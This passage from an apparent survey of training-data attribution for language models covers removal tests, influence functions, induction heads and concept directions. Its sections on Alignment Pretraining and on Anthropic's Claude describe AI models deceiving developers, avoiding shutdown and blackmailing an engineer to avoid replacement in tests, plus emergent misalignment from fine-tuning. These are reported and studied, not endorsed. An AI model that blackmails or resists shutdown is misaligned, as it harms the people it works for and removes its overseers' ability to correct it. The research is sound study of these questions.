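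Misra and Mahowald then removed related constructions as well, repeating other text so that every model read the same amount. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, even though that phrase has nearly the same words in the same order as the target. Removing phrases that treat a plural measure as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way to go", had a much larger effect. The training text also has a simpler pattern, in which adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do. This favours "a beautiful five" over "a five beautiful". Removing enough text to make the two equally common also had a much larger effect, and it made the target phrases less probable than a random removal of the same size did. The models seem to have learned the construction partly from related grammar and partly from a shortcut about which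 words follow "a".

### Removing sentences without a hypothesis

This approach requires the researcher to guess which constructions matter. Dai and colleagues let influence functions choose the sentences instead. They used the 15 phenomena of Patil and colleagues and test pairs from BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs each grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. For each pair, the margin m is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the other, and the loss is

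ℓ = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The gradient of this loss gives each pair a weight of σ(−m). A pair with a margin of 0 has a weight of 0.5, while one with a margin of 3 has a weight of about 0.05. The search therefore looks for sentences that would strengthen the model's weakest preferences.

They trained five models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon, they filtered out the direct evidence and then removed 60,000 influential sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. For comparison, they removed the matched random sentences or the BM25 group instead.

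The table shows accuracy in per cent on held-out pairs for seven of the phenomena, averaged over the five models. A model with no preference would score 50%.

| Sentence pair | Random sentences removed | BM25 matches removed | Influential sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *dress/dresses* crumples | 93.1 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| Craig explored that grocery *store/stores* | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| Tara thinks that *she/herself* sounded like Wayne | 94.4 | 92.7 | 82.7 |
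| Most adults who left Victoria noticed *themselves/herself* | 62.1 | 60.8 | 33.6 |
| *Only/Even* Bill would ever complain | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
| It's herself who *Karen criticized/criticized Karen* | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |
| *Should I/I should* ever join | 33.0 | 22.8 | 3.7 |

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the BM25 matches gave nearly the same accuracy as random removal for 13 of the phenomena. The clearest exception is "Should I ever join", where accuracy fell 10 points further than with random removal, so shared words may have mattered there.

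The damage was also specific to the phenomenon. Compared with the original models, accuracy on a phenomenon fell by a median of 11.4 points when its own influential sentences were removed, but by only 0.3 points when those for another phenomenon were removed. This makes it unlikely that the search had simply found sentences useful for grammar in general. Removing sentences for a related phenomenon, in the same BLiMP category, lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average, against 0.4 for an unrelated one.

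### What the influential sentences share with the construction

Before filtering, direct evidence made up a median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, but it was more common at the very top of the ranking. For sentences such as "There aren't many lights darkening", 90 of the 100 most influential sentences were direct examples, compared with only 15% of the top 60,000. A researcher who reads only the top results would therefore overestimate how much of the rest is direct evidence.

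Dai and colleagues describe the indirect evidence by splitting each filter into its separate conditions. The filter for "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" requires a reflexive pronoun whose verb has a subject, and a relative clause inside that subject. One influential sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", meets the first condition but has no relative clause. They call the share of structural conditions that a sentence meets its structural coverage. Coverage could vary for 11 of the phenomena. In all 11, the influential sentences had 1.3 to 62 times the coverage of the matched random ones (median 4.7), and in nine they also had higher coverage than the BM25 matches.

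The sets of influential sentences overlapped by an average of 11.7% for phenomena in the same BLiMP category and 5.8% for phenomena in different categories. Two sets of this size picked independently would overlap by about 2.5%, so even phenomena in different categories shared more sentences than chance would produce. When Dai and colleagues grouped the phenomena by overlap alone, they recovered three of the five categories that contain more than one phenomenon.

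These patterns suggest that the models built constructions from parts that appeared elsewhere in their training data, but some of the "indirect" evidence is more direct than the name implies. For several phenomena, the filter removes a construction only when it uses words from BLiMP. For example, the filter for agreement between "those" and a noun misses "those products" because "products" isn't on the word list. Dai and colleagues didn't check a sample of the sentences by hand, so they don't know how many direct examples remain. Structural coverage also describes only the sentences, so it doesn't show what the model computes from them.

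### When a large drop is hard to interpret

The largest drops mostly came from phenomena that the models had not learned well. Across the 15 phenomena, the correlation between a model's original accuracy and the extra drop was −0.78. Dai and colleagues infer that a poorly learned phenomenon depends on a small group of sentences or on fragile surface cues. The same may be true of the pairs with "only", which lost 42 points even though the original models scored 82% on them.

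Some of the final scores are too low for forgetting alone to explain. A model that had forgotten the rule should score about 50%, because it would have no reason to prefer either sentence. After the removals, accuracy was below 50% on five phenomena and fell to 6.3% on "It's herself who Karen criticized", so those models consistently preferred the ungrammatical sentence. Removing the sentences evidently changed what the models preferred, but the change may concern the word order of the template rather than the rule for reflexives. We can't tell which from the held-out pairs, because they share their templates with the pairs that guided the search. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the phenomena their models hadn't properly learned. The smaller drops on well-learned phenomena, such as the 8.6 points for "that grocery store", are easier to interpret as damage to grammatical knowledge.

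### Why a null result doesn't clear a set

A model may perform just as well after retraining without certain documents because others teach the same thing, as with the many web pages that give the moon's diameter. Suppose a model recalls a fact stated in k documents with probability k/(k + 1). One document gives a probability of 1/2, and 50 give 50/51, or about 98%. Removing one of the 50 costs

50/51 − 49/50 = 1/2550

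or about 0.04 percentage points. Yet the 50 documents together account for the whole 50/51. An equal share of that is 1/51, or about 2 points, which is 50 times as much as the removal test attributes to each document.

Removing half of the documents also has little effect. With 25 left, the probability is 25/26, a loss of 1.9 points. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the extra drop varied between the five models with a standard deviation of more than 1.9 points for ten of the 15 phenomena, so an effect of this size would be easy to miss. The probability falls sharply only when nearly all the documents are gone, and it is still 75% with three left.

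Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, offer a way to divide the credit. Imagine adding the documents to the training data one at a time, in a random order, and recording how much each one improves the model when it arrives. A document's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders:

φ(i) = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of documents, v(S) is the performance of a model trained on the set S, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out document i. In the example, the first document added raises performance by 1/2, the second by 1/6, and the jth by 1/[j(j + 1)]. The 50th raises it by 1/2550, which is the amount the removal test measures. Since each document is equally likely to be added in any position, its value is the average of these amounts, 1/51.

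Removal can also overstate how much each document contributes. If a model can answer a question only after training on both of two documents, removing either one eliminates the whole ability, so the two measured losses add up to twice the ability. The Shapley value gives each document half the credit. The author of one of 50 articles might likewise reasonably ask for 1/51 of the credit for the model's knowledge. But Shapley values don't predict the result of deleting a document, and an engineer who wants the model to forget the fact needs to know that deleting one article will achieve nothing. Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes a great deal of computation, because 50 different documents form about 10¹⁵ possible training sets.

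Grammar experiments show the same kind of redundancy. When Misra and Mahowald left examples of "a beautiful five days" in the corpus, removing the related constructions did much less harm than when those examples were absent, so either kind of evidence could partly replace the other. Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 random direct examples of the five phenomena that had enough of them. Compared with random removal, this lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points for a type of agreement that kept 87% of its direct examples, but by 7.4 points for another that lost 87%.

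The researcher may also have removed the wrong unit. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who used influence functions to trace toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text. They then penalised clusters of influential tokens during training, about 2% of all tokens, and toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and isolated unusual tokens in harmless text. A researcher who had stopped after the first test might have concluded that the training data explained little of the toxicity.

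### One model or a whole recipe?

Two models trained on identical data can differ because of their initial parameters or the order of the training data. The five original models of Dai and colleagues averaged 55.4% on "It's herself who Karen criticized", with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. The difference between two such models has a standard deviation of about 12 points, even with no change to the data. A researcher who runs a removal test with a single unpaired run per condition could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the removal.

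Whether seed variation is only noise depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Let f(D, s) be a model's performance after training on the data D with the random choices s. For a set of documents A, one can ask about the average effect over all choices, or the effect in one particular run s₀:

recipe effect = average over s of [f(D, s) − f(D without A, s)]

realised effect = f(D, s₀) − f(D without A, s₀)

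Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that researchers often confuse questions about the training recipe with questions about how each example affected a specific model. Reshuffling the data and retraining addresses the first kind, while holding the run fixed addresses the second. The answers can differ because documents that come late in training tend to have more influence. A document may have strongly influenced one model because it came near the end, even though it would have little influence on average over all orders.

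An average effect can differ from the effect on every individual model. Suppose removing a set lowers the score by 40 points in half of the runs and has no effect in the rest, because those models happened to learn the skill from different texts. The recipe effect is a 20-point drop, but no single model loses 20 points. This concern isn't only theoretical, since Biderman and colleagues note that random variation can produce separate clusters of behaviour when a model is close to acquiring an ability. A company choosing data for its next model needs the recipe effect, but someone investigating why a released model gave a harmful answer needs the realised effect, which averaging over seeds could hide.

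### Does text about misbehaving AI make models misbehave?

Models learn from a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction about machines that deceive people and research papers about how this could happen. People often explain bad behaviour in AI models as imitation of these texts. Stories that resemble a model's behaviour are easy to find, so this explanation needs a retraining test. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters.

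The researchers compared four versions of the training data, based on about 550 billion tokens of text. The first was unfiltered. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as the computer HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the main corpus, which they replaced with repeats of other documents to keep the size the same. For the last two, they added synthetic documents to the unfiltered data, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. In one set the AI takes the misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown, and in the other it takes the aligned one. The synthetic documents include news articles, research papers and film plots.

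The test gives the model a scenario and two possible actions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles, blog posts and interviews about AI safety, and 1,503 from textbook material. The synthetic documents describe situations like those in the article questions, so the textbook questions are the held-out queries. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
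|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The two sets of added documents are good controls for each other because they are about equally large, come in the same forms and concern the same dilemmas, but the AIs in them make opposite choices. The 42-point difference on the article questions is therefore hard to attribute to anything except those choices.

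The evidence that negative text causes harm is weaker. Adding documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate by six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each version of the data, and their error bars measure variation between eight ways of phrasing the prompt, not between seeds. The six-point gap could therefore be chance, though a gap of 36 points almost certainly isn't. Because the test uses both answer orders, a model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. A rate of 51% therefore shows no overall preference for misbehaviour, though the model might have strong preferences in opposite directions on different questions.

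Filtering is the only comparison that tests text written by people, and it lowered the rate by 14 and 18 points. But the filter removed neutral and favourable writing about AI as well as negative writing. The experiment also did not train a model with a random 9.3% of documents removed, which would show how much of the change comes simply from losing documents and repeating others. The result supports the claim that ordinary writing about AI affects how a model answers these questions, but not the claim that stories about evil machines are responsible.

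Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on the aligned documents did so 9% of the time. But the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs now did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

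Timing also mattered. When they added the misaligned documents only towards the end of pretraining, the harm could survive post-training. Adding the aligned documents in the final 1% of training worked almost as well as adding ten times as many throughout (15.2% against 13.2% after post-training). This fits Biderman and colleagues' observation that late data has more influence, and it means the same documents can have different effects in different training runs.

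The scenarios are also much simpler than real use. A model that picks the aligned option in a two-choice question may have learned to recognise how responsible answers sound, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the article and the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues say their models are too small to carry out advanced forms of misbehaviour, so they measured the models' preferences rather than their actions.

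### What Anthropic has claimed about Claude

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 would often try to blackmail an engineer in a test set at a fictional company, to avoid being replaced by another system. A year later, The Next Web (2026) reported that the company's researchers believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In a technical post quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company wrote more cautiously that the model "most likely learned" such behaviour through science fiction.

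According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, Anthropic found that training on documents about Claude's constitution (a statement of the values it should have) and on stories about admirable AIs improved alignment. The company said that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 had never used blackmail in testing, while earlier ones did so up to 96% of the time.

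A remedy's success doesn't show what caused the problem, as the results of Tice and colleagues illustrate. Adding documents about aligned AIs reduced misaligned choices far below the level of a model that had read hardly anything about AI, so these documents must do more than cancel the effect of negative text. They might therefore help even if the misbehaviour had another cause. Later Claude models may also have read descriptions of the blackmail test during pretraining, in which case a score of zero is weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. Silicon Canals mentioned this possibility in an article that originally presented science fiction as the proven cause. Its correction of 3 October 2026 calls that explanation the researchers' preferred hypothesis. To test the hypothesis, Anthropic could pretrain one version of Claude without the stories and another without an equal amount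 of unrelated fiction, then put both through the same test.

### The cost of retraining, and cheaper substitutes

Few researchers have enough computing power for such a test. Dai and colleagues used nearly all of their 5,700 GPU-hours to retrain 270 models, at a median of 23 hours each on an Nvidia H100, a fast processor. Finding the influential sentences took only 190 hours on a slower processor. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* required about 20,000 H100-hours, more than three times as much as the whole grammar study. At that rate, 270 models would take 5.4 million hours. Even five seeds for each of the four versions of the data would take 400,000 hours, which explains why Tice and colleagues have only one seed per version.

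Small models can stand in for large ones if the same texts influence both. Dai and colleagues cite evidence from Khaddaj and colleagues (2025) that training data tends to affect small and large models in correlated ways. The tokens that Coalson and colleagues selected with their 160-million-parameter model also reduced toxicity in models of up to a billion parameters, although all the models were trained on the same corpus. But findings by Grosse and colleagues and by Ruis and colleagues suggest that models of different sizes draw on different documents. Even if broad changes to the data affect small and large models in correlated ways, the same individual documents may not matter to both. A small model also can't help explain an ability it doesn't have.

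Another option is to estimate the results of retraining. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, assign each training example to several of K overlapping random subsets. For each subset, they learn a small adjustment to the finished model's internal activity that improves its predictions on the examples in that subset while leaving its other predictions mostly unchanged. They then apply each adjustment to a test query and record how the prediction changes. If y lists these K changes, M records which examples belong to which subset, and w holds the unknown influence of each example, then

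y ≈ Mw

Dagli and colleagues' largest experiment had 1,000 subsets and about 11.4 million examples, so infinitely many values of w would fit. They choose one in which most examples have no influence. If only 50 examples matter, the number of subsets needed should in theory be 50 · log(11.4 million/50), or about 617, up to a constant factor. They report that the method predicts the effects of retraining better than the strongest competing methods and runs more than 12 times as fast, for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

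The method is fast because it makes assumptions that fail in some of the cases above. The equation treats the effect of a set as the sum of its members' effects. In the example with 50 documents, removing each one separately causes a drop of 1/2550. Those drops add up to about 2 points, but removing all 50 documents together causes a drop of 98 points. The method also assumes that few examples matter, which suits a rare fact better than a grammatical preference that depends on tens of thousands of sentences. Because the adjustments approximate the effect of training the finished model on a subset, they may be closer to an extra-training test than to training without the subset from the start.

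Outsiders can't use any of these methods on commercial models with unpublished training data, because they can't search the corpus or remove anything from it. They can train smaller models on public data, as Tice and colleagues did, to find out whether a certain kind of text can produce a behaviour. Only Anthropic has the data to determine whether that kind of text produced the behaviour in Claude's own training run.

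## When does a causal effect reveal a mechanism?

A removal test can show that training texts affected a model's behaviour without showing what the model learned from them. For example, the results of Dai and colleagues don't show whether their models chose "themselves" over "herself" by tracking the structure of the clause or by adding up simpler cues.

If the texts built a particular component, and that component produces the behaviour, three further things should be true. The texts should change the model's answers to new cases in the way this mechanism implies, especially where a rival mechanism implies different answers. Adding or removing the texts should change the component. And blocking the component should stop the texts from affecting the behaviour.

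Much of the evidence concerns induction heads, because researchers can state exactly what these components do.

### How an induction head works

Most language models contain attention heads, which let the model use information from earlier in a text. At each position, a head gives every earlier position a weight and draws most of its information from those with the highest weights.

Suppose an article has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" and now contains "Mrs" again. A previous-token head has already recorded, at the position of "Okafor", that the token before it was "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", an induction head looks for a position with that record, finds "Okafor", and makes it more probable as the next token. The procedure doesn't depend on meaning, so it also works on random tokens. Researchers therefore test for it by showing the model a random sequence of s tokens twice:

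prefix-matching score = average over i of A(s + i, i + 1)

Here A(j, k) is the weight that the head gives to position k when the model is at position j. The second copy of token i is at position s + i, and the token that followed the first copy is at position i + 1. A head that always puts all its weight on that following token scores 1.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues observed that induction heads form quite suddenly during training, just as models get better at using their context. They proposed that the heads underlie much of in-context learning. But the heads and the improvement could appear together without one causing the other.

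### Tracing a head to its training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used influence functions to find the training data behind single heads. They replaced the loss on a query with a measure f of how strongly the head promotes the right token in random repeated sequences. They also limited the calculation to the head's own parameters, θₕ:

score(d) = −∇f(θₕ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d; θₕ)

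A positive score means that training on document d should strengthen the head's copying.

They applied this to four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. In the smallest model, the head they studied forms between about step 1,000 and step 2,000, so they scored all 1.02 million training sequences from that period and selected the top 100,000. They then retrained the model, either removing these sequences by ignoring their gradients or inserting extra copies shortly before the head forms. Removing the sequences delayed or weakened the head, and repeating them made it form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random sequences had almost no effect. The other models gave similar results, as did an experiment on previous-token heads.

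The highest-ranked sequences were very repetitive. They included XML files, LaTeX, program code, database rows and repeated nonsense strings such as "Aczg". To check whether the method had merely found repeated phrases, Chen, Luo and Pan built a control set with the same two- and three-token phrases, matched on features such as domain. The selected sequences still sped up the head's formation more than the control set did.

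They also tested structure separately from content. Another language model extracted about 900 templates from the top 2,000 sequences and wrote programs to generate new text from those templates. Adding this text raised the head's score by 10% to 16% in all four models. This is better evidence for the role of repetitive structure than the list of examples is, because the generated text keeps the patterns but not the original content.

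These experiments show that particular data can change an identified component. They don't show that the component exists in the finished model because of that data, since the heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the intervention. The head kept developing even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the sequences during part of the period. The selected sequences therefore help explain when the head formed, but the researchers attribute its existence to the training data as a whole.

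### Do the heads carry the effect?

In-context learning changed at the same time as the heads. Chen, Luo and Pan measured it as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the first 50, so a lower score means the model benefits more from context. Repeating the selected sequences improved the score, and removing them made it worse. They call this direct causal evidence linking the heads to in-context learning, but concede that a hidden common cause is possible.

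The common cause could be the data. Training on a repetitive XML file updates the whole model, so it could strengthen the induction heads and, separately, other components that use context. The heads and the score would then change together even if the heads contributed nothing to the score.

To separate these explanations, one could change the data and also block the heads. The table shows invented accuracies on an in-context task.

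| | Heads working | Heads blocked, if they carry the effect | Heads blocked, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the repetitive text | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| With the repetitive text | 40% | 20% | 30% |

Blocking the heads lowers accuracy in both cases, so a drop only shows that the model uses them for the task. If blocking them also removes the 10-point gain from the text, they were necessary for that gain. The task should still leave room for a gain when the heads are blocked. If 20% is chance accuracy, the text might have improved another component that only works together with the heads, such as a previous-token head.

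Chen, Luo and Pan ran a similar test for copying. They switched off the head during an artificial copying task and measured how much the correct token's score fell. The fall was larger in models trained with extra copies of the selected sequences and smaller in models trained without them, so at least part of the data's effect on copying depended on the head. But they didn't report the same test for the in-context learning score.

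Other researchers have blocked induction heads in trained models, with mixed results. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models performed at chance on artificial sequences after all their induction heads were removed, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A larger, 3-billion-parameter model still did better than chance without its induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing only the strongest head hurt copying more than removing random heads did in three small models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the multilayer perceptron from the same layer did at least as much damage. Blocking one head can also miss an effect if other heads take over. In the largest Pythia model that Chen, Luo and Pan retrained, changing the data weakened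 some heads and strengthened others.

Good copying alone doesn't prove that induction heads are responsible, because a model can copy well with few of them. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a separate copying component repeated random sequences better than ordinary models did. In one test, they had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models.

### Copying is only part of in-context learning

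The measure of in-context learning matters too, as Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) showed in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two billion-parameter models on the same text, but for one they ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair already seen in the passage. An induction head could predict these tokens, which made up 31.7% of the data. This model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary one at repeating random sequences. Learning from fewer tokens can't explain the drop by itself. Early in training, a control model that ignored the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens repeated sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model that ignored the loss on copyable tokens.

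Şahin and colleagues then gave the models 34 tasks that require an answer not found in the prompt. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" the model should write "Cairo". The model trained without copyable tokens averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%, so these tasks apparently don't depend on strong copying. Yet a loss-based score much like the one Chen, Luo and Pan used got worse over training in the model that copied poorly. When the researchers calculated the score only from tokens that copying couldn't predict, the models no longer differed significantly.

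The score that rose with the induction heads in Pythia may therefore have mostly measured copying. If so, the experiment shows that repetitive text makes a model better at continuing repetitions, which is a much narrower claim than one about in-context learning. The evidence from Şahin and colleagues is limited, though, because their main comparison used one seed per condition, accuracy was low on many tasks, and some copying ability remained.

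In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation of how a model can have one of the two abilities without the other. They found a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words or concepts and matters for tasks such as translation. When they switched off the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text instead of repeating it word for word.

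In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen induction heads directly by mixing short snippets into the pretraining data, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20. In models with 130 and 500 million parameters, strong induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but the models were no better at learning from examples. With a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had the stronger early heads and did best on simple tasks such as capitalising a word.

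Sabry and Belz also removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. In the billion-parameter models, this lowered performance on the simple tasks by 19.5% for the model trained on natural text and 14.5% for the one trained on the repeated snippets. Removing random heads lowered it by 4.0% and 2.6%, respectively. They conclude that training can make a mechanism more visible without making the model depend on it more. The differences between models are uncertain, because removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its score by 17%, which suggests a lot of noise. The snippets also displaced natural text and made the models worse at predicting ordinary writing, which could have hidden a benefit.

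### What the removal of parallel structures adds

The experiment on parallel structures by Chen, Zhao and colleagues helps show how an effect spreads to new cases. One version destroyed pairs of phrases in the training data that follow the same pattern, but spared pairs that end in the same two tokens. If models learn to copy only from these repetitions, copying should have survived. Instead, accuracy above chance on a copying task fell by an average of 81.8%. The 345-million-parameter model scored only 0.6 points above chance, compared with 24.8 when random tokens were replaced instead.

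They infer that models generalise from one kind of parallel structure to another. Part of the drop may have a simpler cause, because their filter could still remove a repeated word if the word before it was different. The results fit those of Şahin and colleagues, whose training method left most other parallel structures intact and preserved the model's ability to produce new answers.

Neither result shows which component of the model is responsible. Chen, Zhao and colleagues only conjecture that models use induction heads to predict parallel structures, much as Han and colleagues had suggested for the texts that ORCA-ICL selected. Dai and colleagues found structural features in influential sentences, but these don't show which component is responsible either.

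### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

Many behaviours, such as flattery or malice, have no component as well understood as an induction head. Researchers may still find a direction in the model's internal activity that correlates with the behaviour. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the behaviour from that activity, or use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity into many separate features.

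Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trace training data to such a direction instead of to one answer. Let a(x) be the activity of a layer when the model processes a test example x, and let v be the direction. The score of a training example d is then

score(d) = −∇(v·a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

A positive score means that training on d should move the model's activity further in the direction v.

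Concept Influence should reduce word matching because it doesn't use the loss on the answer, which includes every token, however incidental. In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice, but also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. An ordinary influence function traced the answer to groups of texts about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence traced it to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Some word matching may remain, since the gradient of v·a(x) still depends on the test example.

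Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. They fine-tuned the model Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. They ranked the examples by influence, then retrained the model either without the most influential ones or on those alone. They used a language model to rate how evil the retrained model's replies were, from 0 to 100.

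Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on a small selection of the data could also be more harmful than training on all of it. Kowal and colleagues report an evil score of roughly 1 after training on all the insecure-code data, and about 10 after training on only the most influential part.

They also tried two shortcuts. The Vector Filter scores an example by v·a(d), the strength of the concept in the model's activity when it processes the example, and is about 20 times faster. Projection Difference subtracts from that score the same quantity for the reply the model would have given by itself, and is about 8 times faster. Both did well on opinions and medical advice but became unreliable when the training data differed a lot from the test questions. On the mathematical mistakes, the Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely.

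The failure makes sense, because a wrong sum doesn't look evil, even if training on many wrong sums makes a model behave worse. The Vector Filter measures how much an example resembles the concept inside the model. This overlap in meaning is more useful than overlap in words, but it doesn't show how training on the example would change the model. The full method uses gradients to estimate that effect and was more robust on such data.

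### Does the direction mean what its label says?

A direction is a list of numbers, and the label "evil" is someone's interpretation of it, which could be wrong. Retraining partly supports the label, since removing data chosen with the direction lowered the evil score. But a direction for crude language or illegal acts might also have lowered the score if these usually occur together with evil in the data. A better check would use examples that separate them, such as a polite plan to rob a widow and a foul-mouthed offer of help. The direction should respond to the first and not to the second. People should judge the examples, since a language model may make the same association as the direction.

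A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, as the classifier did with the random network in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. To show that a direction matters, a researcher has to remove it from the model's activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

Even if the label is correct, the model may not have learned the concept from a few examples. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) reports that no small subset of examples was critical to learning a concept.

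Labels on heads can mislead in the same way. Şahin and colleagues looked at the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the model that copied poorly. Six of them made the correct token less probable, although they attended to the right place. Anyone counting induction heads by this score would have included them. Chen, Luo and Pan partly avoided the problem by measuring what a head adds to the model's output. When they selected data using only its attention pattern, the texts were less effective.

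### When a real cause teaches a shortcut

Suppose training on a set of texts raises a model's accuracy at choosing between "is" and "are" in ordinary sentences from 60% to 88.5%, and training on random texts has no such effect. The texts clearly influenced the model, but they may have taught it to match the verb to the nearest noun instead of the subject. The two strategies usually give the same answer, so the test set needs sentences where they differ.

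| Sentence | Rule: match the subject | Shortcut: match the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet … | is | is |
| The keys to the cabinets … | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet … | are | is |
| The key to the cabinets … | is | are |

In this invented case, 90% of the ordinary sentences are like those in the first two rows, and the rest are like those in the last two. The trained model is right on 95% of the first kind but only 30% of the second, which gives the overall figure of 88.5%. Guessing would give about 50% on the second kind, so a score of 30% suggests that the model often follows the shortcut. If the model started at 60% on both kinds, the texts made it worse on the second.

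The test needs both of the last two rows, because with only "The keys to the cabinet", a model that always prefers "are" would appear to follow the rule. Even a perfect score would rule out only this shortcut, since matching the verb to the first noun also gives the right answer in every row. A model using that strategy would fail on a sentence such as "Behind the cabinets, the key …".

Şahin and colleagues ran a similar test on in-context learning. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples in the prompt, and a model can succeed by copying it. They also used prompts where no example had the right answer. On tasks about whole sentences, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7%, which suggests that most of its success came from answers already in the prompt.

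The model trained without copyable tokens improved from 9.4% to 18.1% on the same tasks. Its training had also discouraged repetition, and avoiding answers already in the prompt is an advantage when none of them is right. The improvement therefore may not reflect a better grasp of the rule. The fairest comparison would use both prompts that contain the right answer and prompts that don't, so that neither copying nor avoiding repetition gives an advantage by itself.

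### Is a reliable effect enough?

Someone who only wants to filter or edit training data might object that the mechanism hardly matters if removing certain texts reliably makes a model safer.

Kowal and colleagues' results on real conversations support this view. Fine-tuning on all of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The Vector Filter, which ignores the effects of training, gave the best result, ahead of the methods that estimate them. With the 5% of the data that it ranked safest, the model still scored 67 for following instructions, but only 0.8 for evil. Sabry and Belz's experiment shows the opposite risk, since an engineer who judged their snippets by induction-head activity would have adopted data that did not improve performance.

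For a routine filtering job, then, it makes sense to judge a method by how the retrained model behaves, but it is harder to tell how far the result extends. An engineer who had tested the Vector Filter only on opinions and medical advice would have had good reason to trust it, and might then have used it on mathematical data, where it sometimes failed. Similarly, an engineer who saw accuracy on "is" and "are" reach 88.5% might add more of the same texts and make the model worse on sentences where the nearest noun isn't the subject.

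Testing on new kinds of data would catch both problems without any theory of the mechanism, but someone has to think of the right data. If we know that the Vector Filter measures resemblance to a concept, wrong sums are an obvious case to try.
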